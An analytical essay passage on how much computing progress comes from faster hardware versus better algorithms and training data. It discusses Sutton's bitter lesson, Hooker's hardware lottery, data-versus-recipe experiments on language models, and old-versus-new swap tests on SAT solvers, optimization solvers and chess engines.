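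This only works if people use faster machines to solve larger problems. Someone who always has 1,000 items needs a million steps with the old method and ten million with the new one, so the old method stays faster on every future machine. A user of the million-step machine can also reach the crossover size without faster hardware by waiting a hundred times longer, if the data fit in memory. Faster hardware should therefore bring old algorithms into use mainly in fields where problems grow with the machines, such as weather simulation.

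The wait also depends heavily on the difference between the exponents. If the new method took 10,000·n^1.5 steps, the crossover size would be 100 million items. Processing them would take 10¹⁶ steps, and machines would become fast enough for that after about 66 years instead of 13. With n^1.9, the crossover size would be 10⁴⁰ items, which hardware would never reach.

It isn't clear how often overhead of this size occurs. Leading constants made little difference in the families where Sherry and Thompson could recover them, which suggests that most of those algorithms didn't wait long for suitable machines. Long waits may be more common in the other families.

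Overhead can also make a good method hard to recognize. A researcher who tried both methods on the million-step machine would see the new one handle a tenth as many items. Mathematical analysis would still reveal a textbook algorithm's better growth rate, but designers of neural networks have to rely mostly on experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that in AI, more computing power allows more experiments and also makes the advantage of some methods larger and therefore easier to notice.

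### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that can make use of more computation, ultimately because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. A researcher's computing power looks fixed over the few years of a typical project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. Sutton says this always helps at first and is satisfying to researchers, but later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way by making the program harder to scale up. The breakthrough eventually comes from researchers who instead used more computation for search (trying out many possibilities) or for learning.

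Sutton gives four examples:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with the addition of programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s.
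- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

Moravec had described the same pattern in programs that read printed text. The good ones on 10-MIPS machines used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once machines passed 100 MIPS.

Sutton's claim is about which ideas last. He doesn't claim that ideas are unimportant. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and someone had to find out how to make them work. Hand-built knowledge resembles the n² method in the worked example, since it needs less computation at first but falls behind as the available computation grows.

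His evidence is four fields where he already knew search or learning had won. He doesn't count the general methods that failed to improve with more computation, or the cases where built-in knowledge survived. Some built-in knowledge survived even in vision, one of his own examples. He says modern networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The improvement in chess depended on faster machines, but Grace attributed only about half of it to them.

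In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asks whether Sutton is right. She grants that making models larger has been the most dependable way to improve them, and says companies also like it because it is easier to plan for than a new technique. But she argues that the bitter lesson doesn't explain why the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Another small model, Aya 23 8B, beats BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker attributes these results to better data and training techniques.

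These four models are good evidence that size isn't all that matters, but Sutton makes a different claim. All four are neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text, and none of them won because programmers had written in rules of grammar. Parameter count is also only part of training compute, since a small model can take a lot of computation if it trains on enough text. Sutton is writing about the long run, so a better method can beat a larger model for a few years without contradicting him.

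### Hooker's hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker argues that the kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which did badly for decades on processors that handled instructions one at a time, then succeeded on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

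Moravec had a similar experience with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that a few AI laboratories owned. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two 20-MIPS desktop workstations could match. The machine's total power was therefore a poor guide to how fast it would run his program, though it worked well for some other calculations.

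In the worked example, the falling prices Sutton describes let a user buy more steps, while a change in the kind of chip alters how fast each method's steps run. If a chip ran only the new method's steps a hundred times faster, the new method would handle 10,000 items on the million-step machine, ten times as many as the old one. If the chip instead sped up only the old method's steps by that much, the crossover size would rise to a million items and the wait would grow from 13 years to 27.

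If computing power is a general resource that keeps getting cheaper, as Sutton assumes, then betting on methods that can use more of it is fairly safe. Hooker argues that the winners also depend on which chips companies find profitable to make. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it is profitable only if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have commercial uses, which in AI means chips for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

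This makes it harder for a different idea to compete. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design intended to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Making those chips cheaper would help competing designs much more. Some of the methods that Sutton calls general may therefore have succeeded partly because they suited the chips that researchers happened to have.

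Both arguments are hard to test. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be a very good idea. Sutton's supporters can always say that a losing method will win once it has more computation.

### Predictions

Hanson's original explanation leads to the most specific prediction. By 2013, progress in serial hardware had slowed, but progress in parallel hardware had not. If researchers need better machines to find better algorithms, parallel algorithms should have kept improving as fast as before, while progress in serial ones slowed. Hanson expected progress in parallel hardware to slow substantially too, once limits on power use forced manufacturers to adopt reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. Algorithmic progress should then slow by a comparable amount.

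A slowdown in serial algorithms would not prove that hardware sets the pace, because researchers may also lose interest in serial algorithms when the faster machines are all parallel. If algorithmic improvements became rare well before gains in serial chip speed slowed, their decline would need another explanation.

The four accounts differ most clearly on what should happen if hardware stops improving.

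| Account | While hardware improves | If hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| More experiments | Researchers find better algorithms as their machines improve | They find fewer |
| Overhead | Published algorithms come into use as problems pass the crossover size | New algorithms still appear, but some remain too expensive to use |
| Bitter lesson | Search and learning overtake hand-built knowledge | Hand-built knowledge keeps whatever lead it has |
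| Hardware lottery | Methods that suit current chips pull ahead | A new kind of chip can still rescue an old idea |

The prediction for the bitter lesson in the last column is an inference, since Sutton assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* does discuss a slowdown. It predicts that manufacturers will rely more on specialised chips as Moore's Law ends, and that this will make progress more uneven across kinds of research.

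The accounts also lead to different advice. Hanson concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would come anyway, if a little later. He also thought huge gains from programs that improve their own algorithms were less likely. That is reasonable if Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity is right, but if it is 2.58, more researchers, or programs doing their work, could make up for a lack of machines. Hooker wants more money for unusual kinds of chips and for software that makes it easy to try an idea on several kinds of hardware. If overhead is the main obstacle, faster machines help only while there are published algorithms left to bring into use, so cutting algorithm research would eventually reduce the benefit of better hardware.

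## The case that AI's efficiency gains come mostly from better data

Researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress in AI indirectly. They collect models with known training compute, test results and release dates, work out how performance rises with compute, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. That remainder, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds suspiciously large, includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as the models' training text. Ho's best guess for the yearly gain implies that training became about a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs don't look that different.

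Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the remainder comes from better data. In his experience, few algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This also depends on having the right problems.

Millidge's clearest example compares two language models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

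The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Some of Qwen3's advantage may also be limited to questions that resemble the tests. Millidge acknowledges this and describes the essay as based on experience rather than detailed evidence.

He also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell. But developers spend far more on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the ratio was 10 or 20 to 1. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a fair point, but it also means we can't tell from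 spending which input caused most of the progress.

Patel had made another argument for data in June, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect training data by querying a public model, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way, so Patel inferred that data must matter more. However, tricks also spread through published papers, which were the source of all 36 innovations Barnett identified in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

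### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student's training compute is counted, but BERT had to be trained first, and the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute.

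Ho notes that researchers usually count only the student model's compute when they measure the gain from distillation, which inflates the result. A developer who already has a teacher model does save compute, but distillation doesn't help much at the frontier. A company whose largest training run took 10²⁵ FLOP can use it to approximate the resulting model with less compute, but not to reach higher capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

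*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study by a team at Meta, compared more than 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures of natural text and synthetic text, which is written by a model. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss (prediction error on unseen text) five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on generated textbooks alone gave notably worse results in many subject areas. Generating the synthetic text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help, which suggests that the gain didn't come mainly from passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

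The data company DatologyAI reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that training on its synthetic text was up to 7.7 times faster than training on open web text, and up to 2.7 times faster than training on an existing synthetic dataset. The measured gain from the same new data therefore depends heavily on the older data chosen for comparison.

How much of the gain data explains also depends on how researchers measure performance. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better data raises benchmark scores but only slightly improves predictions on a fixed body of text. Ho and colleagues based their 2024 estimate on such predictions, so if Byrnes is right, data explains little of the progress they estimated. Meta's result partly answers this objection, because its speedup was measured in loss, or prediction error. But Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled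 models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, and he isn't convinced that data can account for all the gains.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Millidge had suggested directly testing where the gains come from by training an old and a new architecture on old and new data, with compute fixed. Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, ran a version of this test and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026.

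The study used one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and settings such as the learning rate (the size of the adjustments). The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

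They trained combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because comparing loss on one body of text would have favoured models trained on similar text. To calculate a gain, they found the least compute a newer version needed to match an older version's score.

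At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. A model trained on the 2025 text needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match one trained on the 2019 text with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This supports Millidge's view that data contributed more than algorithms, but it tests only part of his argument. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Patel and Han didn't study text written by paid experts or methods of generating synthetic data. The twelvefold gain therefore comes mainly from better ways of extracting and filtering web pages.

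### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. If the gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years (1.57⁶). Their error range for the joint rate, 1.49 to 1.65, gives a six-year total between 11 and 20. Even the low ends of their ranges for the separate gains multiply to 26, which is above that range.

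The meaning of this gap depends on what they held fixed when measuring each gain. The table shows the compute needed to reach the same score, with the compute for the 2025 recipe on 2025 text set to 1.

| Recipe | Text | If they held the other part at 2019 | If they held the other part at 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 15 | 15 |
| 2019 | 2025 | 1.25 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 2019 | 4 | 12 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 1 | 1 |

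In the third column, the improvements overlap, so better text gives a twelvefold gain with the old recipe but only a fourfold gain with the new one. In the last column, they reinforce each other, so the gain from better text is fourfold with the old recipe and twelvefold with the new one. Patel described the second design in his interview with Greenblatt, before the results were in. In both cases, the gain from better data is about 3.2 times the gain from better recipes, so data still ranks above recipes even if the gains aren't independent.

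The table compares the three gains as if they were all measured at the same score. But the size of a gain can vary along the curve of score against compute, which may explain some of the gap.

The evidence that recipes and collections affect scores independently comes from a grid of 49 combinations, seven recipes by seven collections, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han explained 88% of the variance in scores by adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection. But this doesn't guarantee that the compute savings multiply, because gaining five points may take far more extra compute with one collection than with another. They also trained each combination in the grid only once, so the remaining 12% mixes real interactions with noise.

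The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English, and they expect very different results on tests of coding or problem-solving. They also tuned little apart from the learning rate, so they consider the recipe gains less certain than their error bars suggest.

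### A lower estimate from copies of GPT-2

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) reaches a lower estimate by comparing GPT-2 with copies trained by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI apparently trained the largest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Karpathy's copy, trained on text filtered for educational value (FineWeb-Edu), needed fewer than 30 billion to match it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. His copy of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original.

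But OpenAI had gone through a small dataset roughly ten times, while developers training copies on FineWeb-Edu generally use each page only once. Gundlach attributes some of the saving to using more text and matching the amount to the size of the model. He suspects that better quality alone, with the size of the dataset fixed, accounted for a factor of two to four. He concludes that how developers use the data matters more than the data itself, though he finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised benchmarks.

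Repetition probably doesn't explain Patel and Han's larger figure. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was big enough to train it without repeating data. Still, the fourfold gain in the table is within Gundlach's range, so the two estimates may differ less than they seem.

Byrnes suggests a larger factor for data in a recent model that matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the cost. He splits the saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for data. He presents this split only as plausible, and nobody measured the data factor.

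### Larger models

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30,000 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. They suspect that filtering matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large one can train on nearly everything and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times.

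Experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) point the same way. The best share of a web collection to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of compute. If that continued, the best share would reach 100% at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and this kind of filtering would no longer help. That is a long extrapolation, and another formula may fit better at such scales, according to the paper. The best share also rose much more slowly when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and trained it on more tokens. To make models cheaper to run, companies train them on far more text than is compute-optimal, so this setup is closer to current practice.

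*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a more extreme result for training with plenty of compute but limited text. Large models did best with no filter, and even benefited from text that developers usually consider poor.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes through heavily filtered text could beat a single pass through the collection it was filtered from, which was ten times larger. This required changes to the training recipe but held across compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. Patel and Han's objection to strict filtering concerns dozens of passes, so both could be right. The twelvefold gain from data may well shrink in larger models, but it is unclear how fast.

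The 3.7-fold gain from recipes probably understates their importance for a different reason. Patel and Han argue that model research mainly made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to finish. Fixes include moving normalization steps and using FlashAttention, a method that reduces the traffic between a chip and its memory. These fixes do little for a small model that would have trained successfully anyway. In the usual accounting, they even count as growth in compute, because they let a company use 10²⁵ FLOP where an older recipe would have failed.

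### Automated research and the supply of text

Greenblatt objects to grouping better filtering with paying experts for new data. He argued in the interview that moving from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered collection, is "better described as an algorithmic improvement", since researchers can make that kind of progress by running experiments on GPUs. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a similar point about synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by generating a great deal of data from games against itself, but the commenter would credit its progress entirely to the algorithm.

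The distinction affects what might speed up progress. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many of these improvements directly by training models on different data and comparing the scores. They agree that this might make data work much faster once AI can do AI research. Hugging Face has already assigned an AI agent to improve the training mixture for models that handle images and text, a task that had taken five researchers months. But small-scale tests can mislead. An agent that chose its filter at 10²⁰ FLOP would discard 97% of the text, which is far too much for a 10²³ FLOP training run if the results on filtering are right.

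The web would also limit how much automated researchers could gain from filtering data. If only one page in ten were useful for training, a perfect filter would reduce the compute needed tenfold, and no later filter could repeat that gain. Patel and Han therefore describe selecting data from Common Crawl as using up a finite stock.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) places the limit at a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering and expert demonstrations raise quality towards that ceiling. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, perhaps by thinking for longer or practising on problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects the need to do so to slow progress but not stop it. Data in many fields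 has already been approaching the ceiling, so the effect may be small if progress in those fields hasn't slowed.

Millidge thinks algorithms may contribute more as the easy improvements in data run out. By 2025 he saw some signs of this in new attention designs and in Muon, an optimizer that was starting to replace the standard one.

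## What happens when old programs run on new machines

The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms is a swap test, which runs an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine, giving four combinations. Bixby's test of the 1988 and 2003 releases of CPLEX covered only two of these, because both releases ran on the same Pentium 4.

The easiest result to interpret is the time needed to solve one fixed problem. If the new machine runs every step 20 times faster and the new program needs a tenth as many steps, together they solve the problem 200 times faster, whichever change came first. But many comparisons measure how much a program can do in a fixed time, and then the two gains usually don't multiply. The table uses the two methods from the earlier example of overhead.

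| | Old machine (10⁶ steps) | New machine (10¹⁰ steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method (n² steps) | 1,000 items | 100,000 items |
| New method (10,000·n steps) | 100 items | 1 million items |

With the old method, the new machine handles 100 times as many items as the old machine. On the old machine, the new method handles a tenth as many items as the old method. Changing both gives a thousandfold gain, not the tenfold gain obtained by multiplying these two factors. How much of the gain is attributed to hardware therefore depends on which change is made first. If the machine changes first, hardware contributes a factor of 100 and the method a factor of 10, but if the method changes first, it cuts the number of items to a tenth and hardware then raises it 10,000-fold.

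Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) faced this problem in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* when they divided progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. They averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. For gains that multiply, the equivalent is a geometric mean. In the example, this attributes the whole thousandfold gain to the machine (√(100 × 10,000)) and a factor of 1 to the method (√(10 × 0.1)). The total is divided consistently, but the four results are more informative than any percentage calculated from them, because they show that the new method is ten times better on one machine and ten times worse on the other.

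### Logic solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new Boolean satisfiability solvers on both an old and a new machine. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one, bought in 2019, had a Xeon processor running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

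| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | 94 | 191 |

The new machine alone raised the average number of formulas solved by 27, and the new solvers alone raised it by 41. Together they raised it by 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both changed. If we average each one's contribution over the two possible orders of making the changes, the solvers account for 76 of the extra formulas and the machine for 62.

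Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new one. The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas each, and the old solvers 80. But each group solved 124 in total, counting every formula that at least one of its solvers had solved. The researchers conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, which is reasonable for these formulas, although the new solvers' lead is modest.

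Some programs benefited much more than others from the new machine. Grasp solved three more formulas on it than on the old one, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 had won a 2019 solver competition, but it was the weakest of the three new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, though they suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

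They also tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written in the styles of different periods, without special programming tricks. One uses the backtracking search of the early 1960s, which tries a value for a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one. Another solver, in the style of the late 1990s, also learns a new rule from each contradiction to avoid repeating it. It went from 31 formulas to 98. Faster hardware therefore did little for the plain backtracking solver but helped the later one a lot. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search begins, the backtracking solver did much better, going from 4 formulas to 45.

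The set-up probably understates how much hardware contributed. The new machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, but the solvers could use only 512 megabytes of it, and Fichte and colleagues left out solvers that use many processors at once. They also chose formulas that the old solvers and the old machine had some chance of handling. Many formulas from recent competitions are too large for the 1999 machine.

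### Linear and mixed integer programming

Koch and colleagues found that between about 2001 and 2020, algorithms improved by a factor of nine for linear programming and about fifty for mixed integer programming.

To measure the speedup from hardware, the researchers ran 33 linear programs with one old solver, CPLEX 7, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The new machine was 21 times faster on average, with a range of 16 to nearly 47. A second test, using a different algorithm, showed an average speedup of 20 times, but this fell by half when other work kept the rest of the chip busy. To measure the speedup from algorithms, they ran solvers from the early 2000s and from 2017–2020 on the i7, and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one for each model.

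This leaves out new solvers on the old machine, because programs written for modern 64-bit processors won't run on a Pentium III. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the study as if it included that combination. Koch and colleagues multiplied the gains to get total speedups of about 180 for linear programming and 1,000 for mixed integer programming. This is valid only if new solvers would benefit from the new machine as much as CPLEX 7 did. In the satisfiability test, the new solvers benefited far more than the old ones, although that test counted formulas solved rather than time.

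Some of the gains attributed to algorithms also came from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so the ninefold and fiftyfold figures are probably too high as measures of algorithmic progress on these models. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the same benchmark models.

The speedup varied widely from model to model, which the averages don't show. Koch and colleagues compared an old solver on the Pentium III with a new solver on the i7 for nine models, and the new combination was between 33 and 43,725 times faster. A mixed integer solver searches by splitting a problem into branches, such as one where a factory opens and one where it doesn't. On a model called bell5, the old solver examined 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, and the new one examined 915 in 0.03 seconds. On nw04, the model with the smallest speedup,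 the old and new solvers took about the same time on the i7, so nearly all of the gain came from hardware.

### Models that only new solvers can finish

The fiftyfold gain covers only models that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set has 240 models, including 149 that no old solver could solve within that time, even on the new machine. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these 149 models.

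No speedup ratio exists for the newly solvable models, since nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives 830, but 24 hours is only the time limit Koch and colleagues set. They show that the choice of limit can easily inflate the overall speedup. If an unfinished run counts as having taken exactly the time limit, the speedup is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If it counts as a hundred times the limit, as some scoring systems allow, the 24-hour figure becomes 8,125. They therefore report the fiftyfold speedup and the newly solvable models separately.

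Only 14 models in the study took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times faster would have brought only about 14 more within a two-hour limit. According to Koch and colleagues, when an unsolvable model becomes solvable, the reason is almost always better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms then both speed up the solution until the model becomes easy, and later gains come mostly from hardware.

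Linear programs are different because old solvers can eventually solve nearly all of them, given enough memory. The exceptions are enormous models, such as one with 29 million variables that nobody could solve when it appeared in 2008. CPLEX solved it the next year in 139 days, and modern solvers on a large machine take 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues call the initial change from unsolvable to solvable "infinite progress in the first year", and the speedup over about the next ten years was 200-fold.

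*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms in mixed integer programming since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. The thousandfold total from Koch and colleagues is at the bottom of that range. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) compares recent versions of one solver on identical machines, so it measures software progress but not hardware progress.

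### Chess engines

Chess has a long record of ratings, but a rating doesn't translate directly into a speedup. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that could separate the three contributions.

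Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter finds how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old program needs to win. The first match measures improvement at the task the old program was built for, and the second also includes any adaptation to bigger machines. In the example at the start of this section, nearly all the apparent progress is adaptation, because the new method needs ten times as many steps as the old one to handle 1,000 items but a hundredth as many to handle a million.

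In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already run something close to the first match. He slowed Stockfish 8, a strong engine without a neural network, by limiting how many positions it could examine. It still played at Garry Kasparov's level with the computing speed of a 1994 desktop PC. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had used 480 special-purpose chess chips. So Stockfish's strength wasn't just an adaptation to modern machines, although Hippke did not reduce its memory to match the older PC. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum discussion, one participant objected that resources such as storage often mattered as well as speed.

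Hippke found more evidence of adaptation in Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, which needed roughly twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play at a rating of about 3,000. In a reply to Christiano, he added that neural networks gain slightly more than traditional engines from extra computation, and do worse when they have less.

For the second match, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not measure the gap. He then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, while affordable processors had become about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, or about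 62% and 38% of the improvement. Hippke himself calculated from ratings that algorithms account for 50–70%. His games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the proportions may differ at tournament speed.

Jouni (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, repeats an even larger estimate for software from the Stockfish project's chat server. By that estimate, software contributed a factor of 400 and hardware a factor of 10 between about 2010 and 2022. But according to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study of computer chess found hardware roughly twice as important as software. Grace had judged the two about equal.

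These estimates may differ mainly because they cover different periods. According to one reply to Christiano's question, doubling the computation adds about 300 rating points to an engine on a very slow machine, but after ten more doublings, another doubling adds only about 30. Hardware would therefore explain more of the progress in the early decades and less of it recently. The estimates also depend on the standard of play, since an old engine can match another old engine with a modest amount of extra computation but may need an impractical amount to match a modern one.

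### Whether the tests show what caused the gains

A swap test measures how much existing programs and machines each contributed to an improvement. It can't establish whether anyone would have written the new programs without the new machines. A commenter on the essay *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* made this objection to similar comparisons in AI, calling them "time-travel" results. Such comparisons credit faster hardware only with speeding up the finished program, although it probably also helped researchers find that program.

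The commenter argues that most recent AI methods wouldn't exist without cheaper computing. The reasons include Sutton's bitter lesson, the need for trial and error, and the difficulty of convincing anyone that an idea is good when researchers only have enough computing power to test it at a small scale. If hardware simply accounted for half of progress, researchers would still have reached every later result at half the speed even if computers had stopped improving in 2011, when a top graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. That would mean OpenAI eventually trained GPT-4 on 2011 graphics cards, which the commenter finds absurd.

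Some of the programs in the chess comparisons support this objection. Versions of Stockfish from 12 onward evaluate positions with a small neural network, so the software gain that Hippke measured includes the results of computation done during training. Another commenter on Christiano's question gives an extreme example from Go, where the engine KataGo, running on one processor core with almost no lookahead, reaches a rank that old programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. The commenter attributes this mainly to hardware that made neural networks practical, since the underlying search methods are old, but a swap test would credit all of it to software. Christiano had wanted to exclude knowledge that engines acquired through computation that was impractical in the earlier period, or at least to measure its effect.

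The objection is weaker for the logic solvers, which don't depend on a trained network, but their developers still need to run many tests. Fichte and colleagues mention months of running time for experiments with more than ten solvers. On a machine 20 times slower, a month of tests would take 20 months, so a researcher would have to try fewer ideas or use easier formulas.

The commenter concludes that a swap test gives only a lower bound on the importance of hardware. That would follow if hardware influenced algorithms but algorithms didn't influence hardware. If better algorithms also help engineers design chips, as Hanson considered, some of the gain from hardware should be credited to algorithms. For AI, the commenter is probably right that swap tests understate the importance of hardware, but the tests don't measure by how much.

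These results do provide evidence against one explanation for the delay, that the new solvers needed larger machines to overcome their overhead. If that were true, they should have done badly on the 1999 computer. Instead, all three solved more formulas on it than any of the old solvers did, though MapleSat19 beat Grasp by only four. Stockfish 8 would also have been a strong opponent on a 1994 PC. Users of those machines could have benefited from the new programs if someone had known how to write them, though discovering how may still have required faster hardware.

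Another participant in the discussion replied that improving software takes many relatively small experiments rather than one enormous one, which is in line with Barnett's estimates. They gave AlphaGo as a counterexample. DeepMind reportedly tried about 17 configurations before one worked, and the team might have given up if each had cost twice as much.

For some purposes, the cause doesn't matter. The commenter who raised the objection accepts that these comparisons help predict how quickly the cost of running a given system will fall if current trends continue. The comparisons are much less useful for predicting what would happen if a government restricted the supply of chips, because the restriction would also change which experiments researchers could run.

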